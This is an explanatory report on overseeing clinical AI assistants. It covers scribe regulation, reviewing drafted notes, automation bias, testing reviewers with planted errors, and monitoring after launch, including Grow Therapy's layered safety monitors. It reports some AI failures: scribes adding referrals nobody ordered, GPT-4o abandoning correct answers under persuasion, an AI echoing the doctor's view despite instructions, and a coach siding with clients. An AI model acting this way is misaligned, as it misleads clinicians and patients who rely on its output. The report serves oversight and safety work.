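The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) uses nine examples to distinguish scribes from medical devices. A scribe does not become a device by summarizing the conversation, pointing out missing data or suggesting a code for a condition that someone named aloud. It becomes one if the maker intends it to suggest diagnoses or treatments, or to order tests by itself. A disclaimer does not change this if the maker advertises such "insights" elsewhere.

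Doctors have to check the software's advice differently from its record of the consultation. If the note records a diagnosis of pneumonia, the doctor only has to remember whether they made it. When the software itself suggests pneumonia, the doctor must compare the suggestion with the patient's symptoms, the examination and the guidelines, as with any other clinical decision support. The clinic should therefore show suggestions separately from the note and require the doctor to accept or reject each one.

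A scribe can also give advice by mistake. Some of the scribes in the Ontario test added referrals for therapy or blood tests that nobody on the recordings had mentioned. These additions are particularly dangerous because they look like the doctor's own decisions. Under the MHRA's guidance, unintended output does not by itself turn a scribe into a medical device, so the reviewer has to catch it. Users can also cause this by typing an instruction such as "list anything I missed". A clinic that has approved a scribe only for notes should ask the supplier to block such requests.

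### Reviewing the note for the fever and cough

Suppose the doctor has diagnosed pneumonia in the 58-year-old woman and prescribed doxycycline, which is not a penicillin. The scribe produces this draft:

> Four days of fever and cough. Not breathless. No known drug allergies. Crackles over the right lung. Abdomen soft. Impression: pneumonia. Plan: doxycycline 200 mg once a day for five days. Blood tests. Review in one week.

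It reads well and gets the diagnosis right, but it contains an error of each kind that the doctor should look for.

| Check | What actually happened | How the doctor can find the error |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies | Penicillin gave her hives and a swollen face. | Compare the note with the allergy list and the chatbot's history, and ask her if they disagree. |
| Medicines and doses | The doctor prescribed 200 mg on the first day and 100 mg a day after that. | Compare the note with the prescription. |
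| Negatives | She gets breathless on the stairs. | Stop at every "no" and "not", and remember what she answered. |
| Findings never examined | The doctor did not examine her abdomen. | Delete any finding from an examination that did not take place. |
| Plan | The doctor ordered no blood tests and told her to seek urgent care if her breathing got worse. | Compare the note with the orders, then add any missing advice. |

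Advice missing from the note is the hardest error to spot, so the doctor should recall the few facts the note must contain before reading the draft. Repeating the allergy, the medicine and the plan aloud at the end of the visit also helps, because it gives the scribe a clear statement to work from and lets the patient correct it. This routine is based on errors reported in the studies, but it has not been tested.

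The doctor should finish the review before the next patient comes in, while the visit is still easy to remember. Ontario's AI scribes did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked the note, and the province's Auditor General recommended adding that requirement. A confirmation box makes it clear who is responsible, although a doctor can tick it without reading the note.

### Whether the review takes longer than the scribe saves

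If a doctor sees 20 patients a day and takes two minutes to check each note, checking takes 40 minutes a day. Studies have found that assistants save less time than that.

In the UCLA trial, doctors using the Nabla scribe cut their time per note by 41 seconds, compared with 18 seconds in the control group. Those using Microsoft's DAX Copilot saved no significant time. In a Wisconsin trial, 66 clinicians received a scribe at randomly assigned times over 24 weeks, according to the website Rethinking Clinical Trials. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by about 22 minutes a day, with no loss of note quality. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) states that the scribe's maker did not fund the trial.

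Two other studies were not randomized, so clinicians who chose to use a scribe may have differed from the others. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that scribes saved 73 seconds per visit. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* reports a saving of 16 minutes per eight-hour day in a study of 8,581 clinicians, 1,809 of whom had adopted a scribe.

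| Study | Randomized | Minutes saved per day |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA, Nabla | Yes | 8, for 20 notes |
| UCLA, DAX Copilot | Yes | No significant saving |
| Wisconsin | Yes | 22 |
| Emergency department | No | 24, for 20 visits |
| 8,581 clinicians | No | 16, in an eight-hour day |

The UCLA figure probably understates how much time a regular user would save. Doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits, but the trial averaged the time over all their notes. If the whole saving came from the visits with Nabla, it saved about 78 seconds in each of them (23 seconds ÷ 0.295), or 26 minutes for 20 patients.

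Only the extra time that the new review takes over the old one should be subtracted from these savings, not the full 40 minutes, because the time doctors spent on their notes should already include any checking they did. The studies do not report how much of that time was checking. At 20 patients a day, an extra 23 to 78 seconds per note would cancel the saving, depending on the study. A doctor who used to skim each draft for half a minute and now spends two minutes on it would lose time by any of these estimates.

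A scribe may still be worth having. Doctors in both trials reported less work exhaustion, though the UCLA researchers want larger trials to confirm this. NHS England also hopes that scribes will make room for more appointments, but if a clinic fills the saved time with patients, its doctors will have more notes to review in less time. The clinic should first schedule time for review, measure how long the reviews take, and only then decide whether there is room for another patient.

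## Why clinicians miss the assistant's errors and what helps

A doctor with enough time to check a draft can still miss its errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research on the two kinds of mistake that automation bias produces. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice, for example by prescribing the amoxicillin that the assistant suggested. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the software did not point it out.

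Even specialists make errors of omission. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The readers could find many of these cancers without help, but the figures do not apply directly to routine screening because the researchers had chosen unusually many cases that the AI got wrong.

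### Why a wrong answer is easy to accept

Time pressure favours agreement because a doctor can accept a suggestion with one click but may have to open the record, question the patient again and type a replacement to reject it. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that automation bias is most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. Many consultations meet all three conditions. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review that attributes automation bias to how people divide their attention. If that is right, telling doctors to be careful will do little, because a doctor who is listening to a patient has no spare attention for the screen.

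*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports that people have taken ChatGPT's polished style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer is accurate. Language models may therefore cause more automation bias than older software, but Sánchez found no study that tested this directly. People also over-rely on other people. In one experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert.

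Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees. If the doctor reads "viral bronchitis" before examining the 58-year-old woman with a fever and a cough, the crackles in her lung may seem less important. In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The readings had no consequences for patients, however, and a clinic would probably soon stop using an assistant that was wrong this often.

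Vigilance also declines when errors are rare. A doctor who reviews 30 outputs a day encounters one or two errors a day if 5% of outputs contain one. If only 0.5% do, the doctor encounters one about every seven working days and has little reason to expect one in the next draft. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. They connect it to a 1983 observation that the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Much of their evidence on AI comes from software developers, but doctors who sign dozens of drafts a day have a similar task.

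### Planted errors and doctors trained in AI

Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from bad advice (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

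Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
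|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The simple differences are 11.6 and 14.4 points, so people can describe the same result as a drop of 12 points or of 14.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice must have got the diagnosis right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors, because the average of 90.5% and 62% is about 76%. Only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

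The trial does not show that doctors with a flawed assistant do worse than doctors with no assistant, because the comparison group had good advice from ChatGPT. Some of the gap may be due to the physicians with flawed advice missing out on that help, and some may be due to their giving up correct ideas. Sánchez points out another limit, that every participant had taken the course. The trial therefore shows that 20 hours of training did not make these physicians immune to the assistant's errors, but they might have done even worse without it. A clinic should still train its staff, but it should not assume that trained staff will catch errors.

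### Drafted replies to patients

Many clinics also use language models to draft replies to patients' written questions. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, judged 58% of GPT-4's drafts acceptable without editing and 7% unsafe if left unedited. Newer models probably write fewer unsafe drafts, but at that rate, 1,000 drafts would include 70 unsafe ones, and clinicians would have to catch at least 60 of them (86%) to let no more than ten through.

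*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In trials in working clinics, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. In a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, drafts often missed clinical context, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026).

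Frequent editing is weak evidence that clinicians catch the dangerous errors. A doctor can shorten the greeting, soften a sentence and still leave a wrong dose in place. A clinic assessing the safety of its messages should therefore check what clinicians change as well as how often they make changes.

Careful review can work well. *For the record*, the September 2026 review of AI scribes, includes a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those reviewers had good reason to expect errors because most drafts were poor. In a separate simulation, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, and few doctors have that long between patients.

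### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining a doctor's judgement with an AI's. Seventy US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customized version of GPT-4. In one group, the AI gave its diagnoses and next steps before the doctor answered. In the other, the doctor answered first, pasted the answer and the case into the system, and could then revise the answer. The system could also compare the two opinions and criticize each diagnosis.

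| Result | AI first | Doctor first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses | 3% of cases | 48% of cases |

Doctors scored 75% before they saw any AI advice. The three-point difference between seeing the AI's advice first and seeing it second could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher.

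The trial does not establish that the AI should always go first. The AI scored 87% by itself, so anything that made doctors follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. Because the researchers did not plant errors in the AI's advice, the trial does not show which order protects patients better when the AI is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* summarizes other research that found people rely less on bad advice if they have to decide before they see it.

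Forming their own opinion before reading the AI's did not fully protect the doctors. After they read the AI's opinion, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Yet 97% of this group agreed that the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their differential diagnosis, so confidence is a poor way for a clinic to judge whether the advice helped.

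The last row of the table shows that the AI often repeated the doctor's answer when the prompt included it, even though it was instructed to ignore that answer. A doctor who sees the AI agree may take this as independent confirmation, when the AI is partly repeating the doctor's own view. The researchers analysed only a sample of 58 cases, after the trial, but the difference is large.

A clinic can avoid both kinds of anchoring by having the doctor record a working diagnosis first and then sending the AI only the facts of the case. The software can then compare the two answers. For the woman with a fever and a cough, the doctor would type "pneumonia" before opening a list with bronchitis at the top, and the disagreement would be a reason to look again at the crackles. Typing a single diagnosis takes a few seconds, but the method works less well if a rushed doctor enters something vague like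 "chest infection" just to open the next screen.

### Explanations and accuracy cues

Developers often add an explanation to each suggestion so that doctors can spot faulty reasoning. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but don't necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the cause of acute respiratory failure. A deliberately biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The bias caused that drop, and the explanations may not have added to it, but they did not help the clinicians notice the bias.

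Persuasive explanations can make this problem worse. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made participants rely more on the AI's predictions but did not improve their accuracy on average. With persuasive explanations, fewer participants outperformed the AI. An earlier study that Bokov and colleagues cite similarly found that physicians agreed with a diagnosis more often when a model explained it, even though the explanations contained errors.

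Doctors use an assistant's reasoning to judge its answer. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians ranked three outputs for each case. They rejected the reasoning of the model GPT-o3 as circular or invented in 50 cases, and in 49 of these they did not rank its answer first. Checking the reasoning helps doctors catch wrong answers that are badly argued, but it fails when a model writes a convincing argument for a wrong diagnosis, which language models are good at. The physicians in that study both trusted wrong outputs and distrusted correct ones.

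Experience may also help. In experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced primary care physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Clinics should therefore be more careful about showing persuasive explanations to patients and new staff.

Explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking them is much easier than solving the whole problem, according to *Trusting the Tool*. One doctor in Everett's trial noticed that the AI had wrongly described a patient as having a fever when the case gave a temperature of 99.6 °F. The most useful explanations are therefore short statements that the doctor can compare with a source. For an antibiotic, "no penicillin allergy on the list, last updated in 2019" gives the doctor something to check, unlike "amoxicillin is an effective and well-tolerated first choice," which sounds more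 like medical reasoning.

Accuracy cues, which remind doctors how reliable the model is, take less time to read than explanations. Lahore University of Management Sciences registered a randomized trial of these cues with doctors who use ChatGPT-5.1. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva) describes the intervention as an anchor based on the model's baseline accuracy, combined with a cue for the particular case.

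The case-specific cue probably matters more. If a doctor who is right 75% of the time learns that the model is right 90% of the time, it is sensible to follow the model, but the doctor will then also follow it when it is wrong. A cue can protect the patient only if it makes the doctor doubt wrong answers more than right ones. The model's own confidence may not be a useful cue, since AMIE's confidence in the Boston study was unrelated to whether its diagnosis was correct. The product's measured accuracy on similar cases, such as patients whose allergies appear only in old letters, would be a better basis.

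### Written reasons and second-model checks

Requiring a written reason slows the doctor down and leaves a record. In a September 2026 opinion article that Sánchez cites, Sokol recommends that clinicians be able to give a reason for accepting or rejecting advice, other than that the system produced it, and that they write the reason down. This remedy is untested and can backfire. If only a rejection requires a reason, accepting becomes easier. The Nigerian health workers who had to explain every error they reported hardly reported any. Gitau wants interfaces that make disagreement easy. A clinic could ask for a reason when a doctor accepts a high-risk suggestion, such as a new antibiotic, and let the doctor reject other suggestions with a click. The reason should be a fact about the patient, such as "no allergy, confirmed with her today".

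A second model can check the first without fatigue, but it can be persuaded to abandon a correct answer. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) measured how often GPT-4o changed its answer after it was shown someone else's opinion.

| What GPT-4o saw | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| An opinion alone | 1.2% | 19.6% |
| An opinion from someone with professional authority | 3.8% | 28.3% |
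| An opinion with an explanation | 31.2% | 93.5% |
| An opinion with authority and an explanation | 38.7% | 97.8% |

Explanations moved GPT-4o towards the right answer even more often than towards the wrong one, so showing it a good argument can help. But a checker that mostly follows the doctor's argument adds little to the doctor's own judgment. The second model should therefore see the patient's details and the proposed action, but not the reasoning of the doctor or the first model.

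A second model that checks the assistant's output helps less if it misses the same errors as the doctor. Suppose the assistant makes 50 errors, the doctor catches 60% of them and the second model catches 80%. If their misses are unrelated, 4 errors get past both (50 × 0.4 × 0.2). If the doctor also misses every error that the model misses, 10 get through. Two models trained on much the same text may well share mistakes, and neither can detect a symptom that nobody recorded. The second model also raises false alarms, which contribute to alert fatigue.

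### Loss of skill

A reviewer has to know the work well enough to recognize a bad answer, and someone who relies on AI every day may slowly lose that knowledge. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software marks possible polyps on the screen. A 2025 study at four Polish centres covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before their centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it in the three months after.

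Researchers in the colonoscopy study suggested that constant exposure to AI can leave doctors less motivated and less focused, Scientific American reports. But they did not randomly assign the procedures, and patients or working conditions may have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the heavier workload could explain some of the drop.

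Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no evidence that doctors in Norway lost skill after using AI. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The study measured the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of procedures before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% of procedures before they used AI, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for which doctor performed each procedure, the researchers found no significant difference between the two periods without AI in either group.

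Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A doctor who gets used to the markings may search less carefully on days without them and recover after a while. The Norwegian study was also too small to rule out a real loss. Its plausible range for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 procedures in the last period.

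It is unclear how far this applies to consultations. Finding a polyp requires watching live video closely, and the software does part of the watching. In a consultation, a doctor has to decide what to ask, connect the answers and notice what is missing. A history-taking chatbot could leave doctors with less practice at asking about danger signs, but neither colonoscopy study measured anything like this. The risk is probably greatest for trainees, who might never learn to take a good history if a chatbot always takes it first. A clinic can limit the risk with little effort by having every doctor see some patients without the assistant.

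### When review does more good than harm

Reviewers also change correct outputs by mistake. In the simulated AMIE cases, doctors' edits lowered the quality of the diagnosis more often than they improved it. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) reports that an August 2026 article in JAMA also raises the possibility that supervision sometimes makes the result less accurate.

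In an invented example, an assistant produces 1,000 outputs, of which 5% contain an error. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly changes 3% of the correct outputs. The review prevents 30 errors (50 × 0.6) and adds about 28 (950 × 0.03), so it barely helps. If a better assistant makes errors in only 2% of outputs, the same reviewer prevents 12 errors and adds about 29. The review now adds more errors than it prevents because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to change wrongly.

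Let f be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. As before, e is the share of outputs that are wrong and c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. If all errors are equally harmful, review reduces their number when

e × c > (1 − e) × f

which is the same as e > f / (c + f). With c at 60% and f at 3%, the assistant must be wrong in more than 4.8% of its outputs for the review to help.

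But errors are not equally harmful. Let s be the average harm from the errors that the reviewer catches, h the average harm from a wrong change, and d the cost of the reviewer's time and any delay. Review is then worth having when

e × c × s > (1 − e) × f × h + d

This is the earlier test for advance review (e × c × s > d), but with the harm from wrong changes counted separately from d. The table leaves out the rest of d and assumes that the errors the reviewer catches are ten times as harmful as the errors the reviewer adds.

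| Share of outputs with an error | Errors prevented per 1,000 | Errors added per 1,000 | Harm prevented, weighted | Harm added, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 28 | 300 | 28 |
| 2% | 12 | 29 | 120 | 29 |
| 0.4% | 2.4 | 30 | 24 | 30 |

With this weighting, review helps as long as more than about 0.5% of outputs contain an error. Review is therefore easy to justify for antibiotic prescriptions, where it may prevent a severe allergic reaction and a reviewer's wrong change usually leaves the patient with a second-best drug, but much harder to justify for the wording of an appointment letter.

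Because of the weighting, s is small if the reviewer catches spelling mistakes but misses wrong doses, however high c is. A clinic therefore needs a separate catch rate for serious errors. It also can't assume that c stays at 60% as the assistant improves, because people become less vigilant when errors are rare.

Reviewing only some outputs can leave fewer errors than reviewing all of them. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 outputs concern patients with complicated records and contain 12 of the 20 errors. Reviewing only these 200 prevents about 7 errors and adds about 6. Reviewing the other 800 would prevent about 5 and add about 24. A clinic can also reduce the rate at which reviewers add errors by having a colleague confirm any change to a diagnosis or a drug before it takes effect.

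### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A clinic can measure c and f for its own doctors by adapting Qazi and colleagues' method to everyday work.

1. **Estimate the real error rate.** Have an experienced clinician recheck a random sample of the assistant's outputs with plenty of time and access to the full record.
2. **Build the test cases.** Write invented patients and save the assistant's output for each, because a model can give different answers to the same case. Correct any errors, then plant known ones in a small share of the outputs.
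3. **Include omissions.** Leave out an allergy or a question about breathlessness in some cases, as well as adding wrong statements in others.
4. **Keep the working conditions realistic.** Use the normal screen and the normal time limit, and spread the cases over several weeks. Run the test in a training copy of the record system, so that no planted error can reach a patient.
5. **Tell the reviewers that a test is taking place**, but not which cases contain errors. Promise that nobody will use the results to discipline them.
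6. **Count four things:** the errors that reviewers corrected, the errors that they noticed but corrected badly, the correct outputs that they made worse, and the time they took.

Small tests give only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, it is probably between 50% and 70%. To plant 100 errors at a rate of 5%, a clinic needs 2,000 outputs. Ten reviewers could each check ten outputs a day for 20 working days. At a minute and a half per output, each reviewer would spend five hours in total. A smaller clinic could pool its results with others that use the same product.

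The planted errors should not be much more common than real ones. Half of the cases in Qazi's trial had errors, and reviewers who find an error in every second case will soon start looking for the next. If the assistant's real error rate is 1%, even a planted error rate of 5% probably makes reviewers look slightly better at catching errors than they are.

Suppose ten reviewers complete the test. They catch 60 of the 100 planted errors and wrongly change 57 of the 1,900 correct outputs (3%). The most useful part of a real test would be a breakdown of the results by type of error.

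| Planted error | Caught | What the clinic could do |
|---|---|---|
| A penicillin for a patient with a recorded allergy | 23 of 25 | Keep the review and add a fixed rule that blocks the drug |
| A dropped "no" or "not" in a test result | 17 of 25 | Show the original result next to the summary |
| The wrong diagnosis at the top of the list | 14 of 25 | Have the doctor record a diagnosis before seeing the list |
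| No question about breathlessness | 6 of 25 | Make the question compulsory in the chatbot |

The average of 60% would hide that these reviewers miss three quarters of the unasked questions. More training or a sterner warning is unlikely to fix that, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. The clinic should change the chatbot and then repeat the test with new cases. It should also repeat the test every year and include some cases without AI output, since a falling score on those would be an early sign that its doctors are losing skill.

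## Monitoring the assistant after launch and answering for harm

The clinic has to check the assistant's everyday output to find out whether the assistant has got worse since launch, or makes more mistakes with some patients than with others. A yearly test with planted errors can't show this, because it only measures how well the reviewers catch errors with invented patients. The clinic also has to decide in advance who can switch the assistant off and who answers to a patient who comes to harm.

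### Little evidence of oversight after launch

Researchers rarely describe what happens to clinical AI after launch. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarizes a review of 12 studies of AI in clinical use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the AI afterwards. The reviewers also published a six-point checklist that covers the process from initial design to maintenance after launch.

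Yesil concludes that human oversight vanishes when the software goes live, which is more than the review can show. A hospital may have a monitoring routine that the published study leaves out. Evans (2026) notes that reporting guidelines for this kind of software cover the involvement of health professionals poorly, so researchers have little reason to describe it. The review is also small. Even if its 12 studies were a random sample of deployments, finding no such mechanism in any of them would be compatible with about one deployment in five having one. Yesil does not explain how the reviewers chose the studies or whether any of them concerned an assistant based on a language model.

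The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports that about a quarter of US hospitals in a survey used FDA-cleared AI for medical images in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. Hospitals that wanted to monitor their AI had little guidance. A 2024 review, *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, found 39 sources on the subject, of which two thirds were opinion papers, narrative reviews or simulations, and only one was a guideline.

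An assistant still needs monitoring after a regulator approves it. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025 and found only three devices with a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Problems also often appear early. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 60 of the 950 AI devices the FDA had authorized by November 2024 were involved in 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. None of these devices used generative AI, but the pattern is a good reason to check a new assistant most often in its first year.

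### What to watch

| What to watch | How to collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | A clinician rechecks a random sample of outputs every month. | The clinician misses errors too. |
| Acceptance and override rates | The software logs what doctors accept, change or reject, and how long they take. | Fewer overrides can mean better output or less careful doctors. |
| Differences between patient groups | The clinic compares error rates by age, sex, language and disability. | A small group provides too few outputs to judge. |
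| Incidents | Staff and patients report harm and near misses. | People may stay silent because reporting takes too long. |
| Changes to the software | The vendor gives notice, and the clinic reruns fixed test cases. | The vendor may not count new instructions as a change. |

Override rates are hard to interpret without the error rate. Suppose doctors rejected 20% of antibiotic suggestions in January and 5% in June. If the error rate in the monthly samples fell by as much, the assistant has probably improved, but if it stayed the same, the doctors have probably stopped checking.

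The reasons for overrides can be more useful than their number. Dr Luckraj, a former chief medical officer at Healthdirect Australia, told Pulse+IT that feedback from clinicians' overrides was one of the most valuable safeguards in the AI triage service she ran. This feedback helps only if it reaches people who can change the software. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* (2026) warns that feedback may not reach them without a structured process, and that hospitals may also keep poor records of which software version was running.

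A clinic may take weeks to discover some errors, such as sending a patient with pneumonia home with a diagnosis of bronchitis. *Validation is not enough* (2026) lists signals that are available sooner for a widely used hospital sepsis alarm, such as missing data, how often the alarm goes off and how quickly staff respond. For an antibiotic assistant, a clinic could track the number of patients with an empty allergy list and the share of suggestions that are penicillins. A sudden jump in either shows the clinic where to check for problems, but does not prove that anything is wrong.

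Unannounced changes to an assistant are the hardest to notice. A vendor can replace the language model, rewrite its instructions or add a feature while the product keeps its name. After a year of reviewing AI scribes, Australia's device regulator reported "scope creep", including AI that influences clinicians' decisions, according to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) adds that a model's behaviour can change even if nobody modifies the model, because the patients, the clinic's practice or the data from other systems change.

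A fixed set of test cases can reveal many changes to the software. The clinic writes cases for 100 invented patients, runs each several times at launch to learn how much the answers normally vary, and reruns the set every week and after every announced update. If the assistant avoided penicillins for all ten patients allergic to them at launch and now suggests amoxicillin for two, the clinic should find out why before doctors see more suggestions. The contract should require the vendor to announce a new model and let the clinic test it before doctors use it.

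### How many outputs to check

A clinic can also use the 3/n rule for tests without a serious error to work out how many outputs to check. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of an error that occurs at a rate of p, it needs a random sample of about 3/p outputs (exactly, ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)). If the error occurs once in 200 outputs, the clinic needs to check about 600.

| True error rate | Outputs to check for a 95% chance of seeing an error | Time at two minutes each |
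|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 2 hours |
| 1 in 50 | 149 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 200 | 598 | 20 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 hours |

The table assumes that the reviewer recognizes every error. If they catch only 60%, the clinic needs to check about 1,000 outputs instead of 600 to find an error that occurs once in 200.

A random sample also contains few patients from small groups. If 5% of patients need an interpreter, a sample of 600 includes about 30 of them. Even if all 30 outputs are correct, the true error rate for these patients could be nearly 10%. The clinic should draw a separate, larger sample for any group it has reason to worry about.

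Finding one error is easier than noticing that errors have become more common. At a rate of 1 in 200, a monthly sample of 600 contains three errors on average, but some months will have none and others six. If the clinic acts when it finds seven or more, it will have a false alarm in about 3% of months. It will notice a quadrupled error rate in the next sample 95% of the time, but a doubled rate only about 40% of the time. Monthly sampling is therefore too slow and too coarse to protect patients from severe errors, and the clinic needs to act on a single severe error.

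### Human on the loop in 350,000 coaching conversations

Some assistants produce far more than clinicians can read. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, monitors an AI coach its clients can talk to between sessions. The coach had 352,649 conversations in about ten months. No clinician approves its replies, so this is human-on-the-loop oversight, and it has three layers.

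The first is preventive design. Psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which forbid it to diagnose, recommend medicines, change a treatment plan or handle a crisis. Before each release, the team tests the coach on simulated clients. One asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals that they are taking too much of a prescribed drug.

In the second layer, a separate language model reads every message from the client during the conversation for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, partner violence or a medical emergency. If the concern is mild, the coach asks whether the client is safe and offers resources. If it is serious, the software pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access.

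In the third layer, another model scores every conversation, and psychologists and social workers read some of them. They prioritize safety events, read a larger share of low-scoring and very long conversations, and sample at random from those the software did not flag. They report their findings to the engineers. In one case, the reviewers noticed that the software was unnecessarily sending clients with panic symptoms to crisis services, and the team adjusted the threshold. The reviewers also found that the coach tended to take the client's side in personal conflicts. The team gave the model less of the earlier conversation, and its scores on this point improved.

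Looking for patterns instead of reading every conversation mainly saves clinicians' time. The coach has about 1,160 conversations a day, which would take 97 hours to read at five minutes each. Reading them all might not find more of the dangerous ones either, because, as Scult and colleagues point out, even highly motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. Reviewers who look for patterns can also find faults, such as siding with the client, that may seem harmless in any single reply.

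What the system misses is less clear. Clinicians confirmed poor quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. The flags are therefore much better than chance, but they may still miss most of the poor conversations. If the software flags a share q of all conversations, the flagged ones contain this share of the poor ones:

4q / (4q + 1 − q)

If the software flags 5% of conversations, it finds only 17% of the poor ones. It would have to flag 20% to find half. Scult and colleagues do not report what share the software actually flags, how many conversations clinicians read or how many dangerous messages the second layer missed. Three of the five researchers work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it and the fifth collaborates with it.

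A coach also has an easier job than an assistant that diagnoses. If it agrees too readily with a client about a friend, the therapist can usually correct this at the next session, but a dose of amoxicillin can't be undone once the patient has taken it. A client in danger often reveals it in their messages, which the second model reads. But the 58-year-old woman with pneumonia will not mention her breathlessness unless the chatbot asks, and a model that reads only her messages can't flag a symptom she hasn't mentioned. Coaching can still do serious harm. News reports have linked mental health chatbots to delusions and suicides, and Illinois, Nevada and Utah have restricted or banned them.

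A clinic could reasonably use the three layers for general health information, or for a chatbot that takes patient histories and must ask about danger signs. Grow Therapy's experience is no evidence that the layers would make it safe to let an assistant prescribe.

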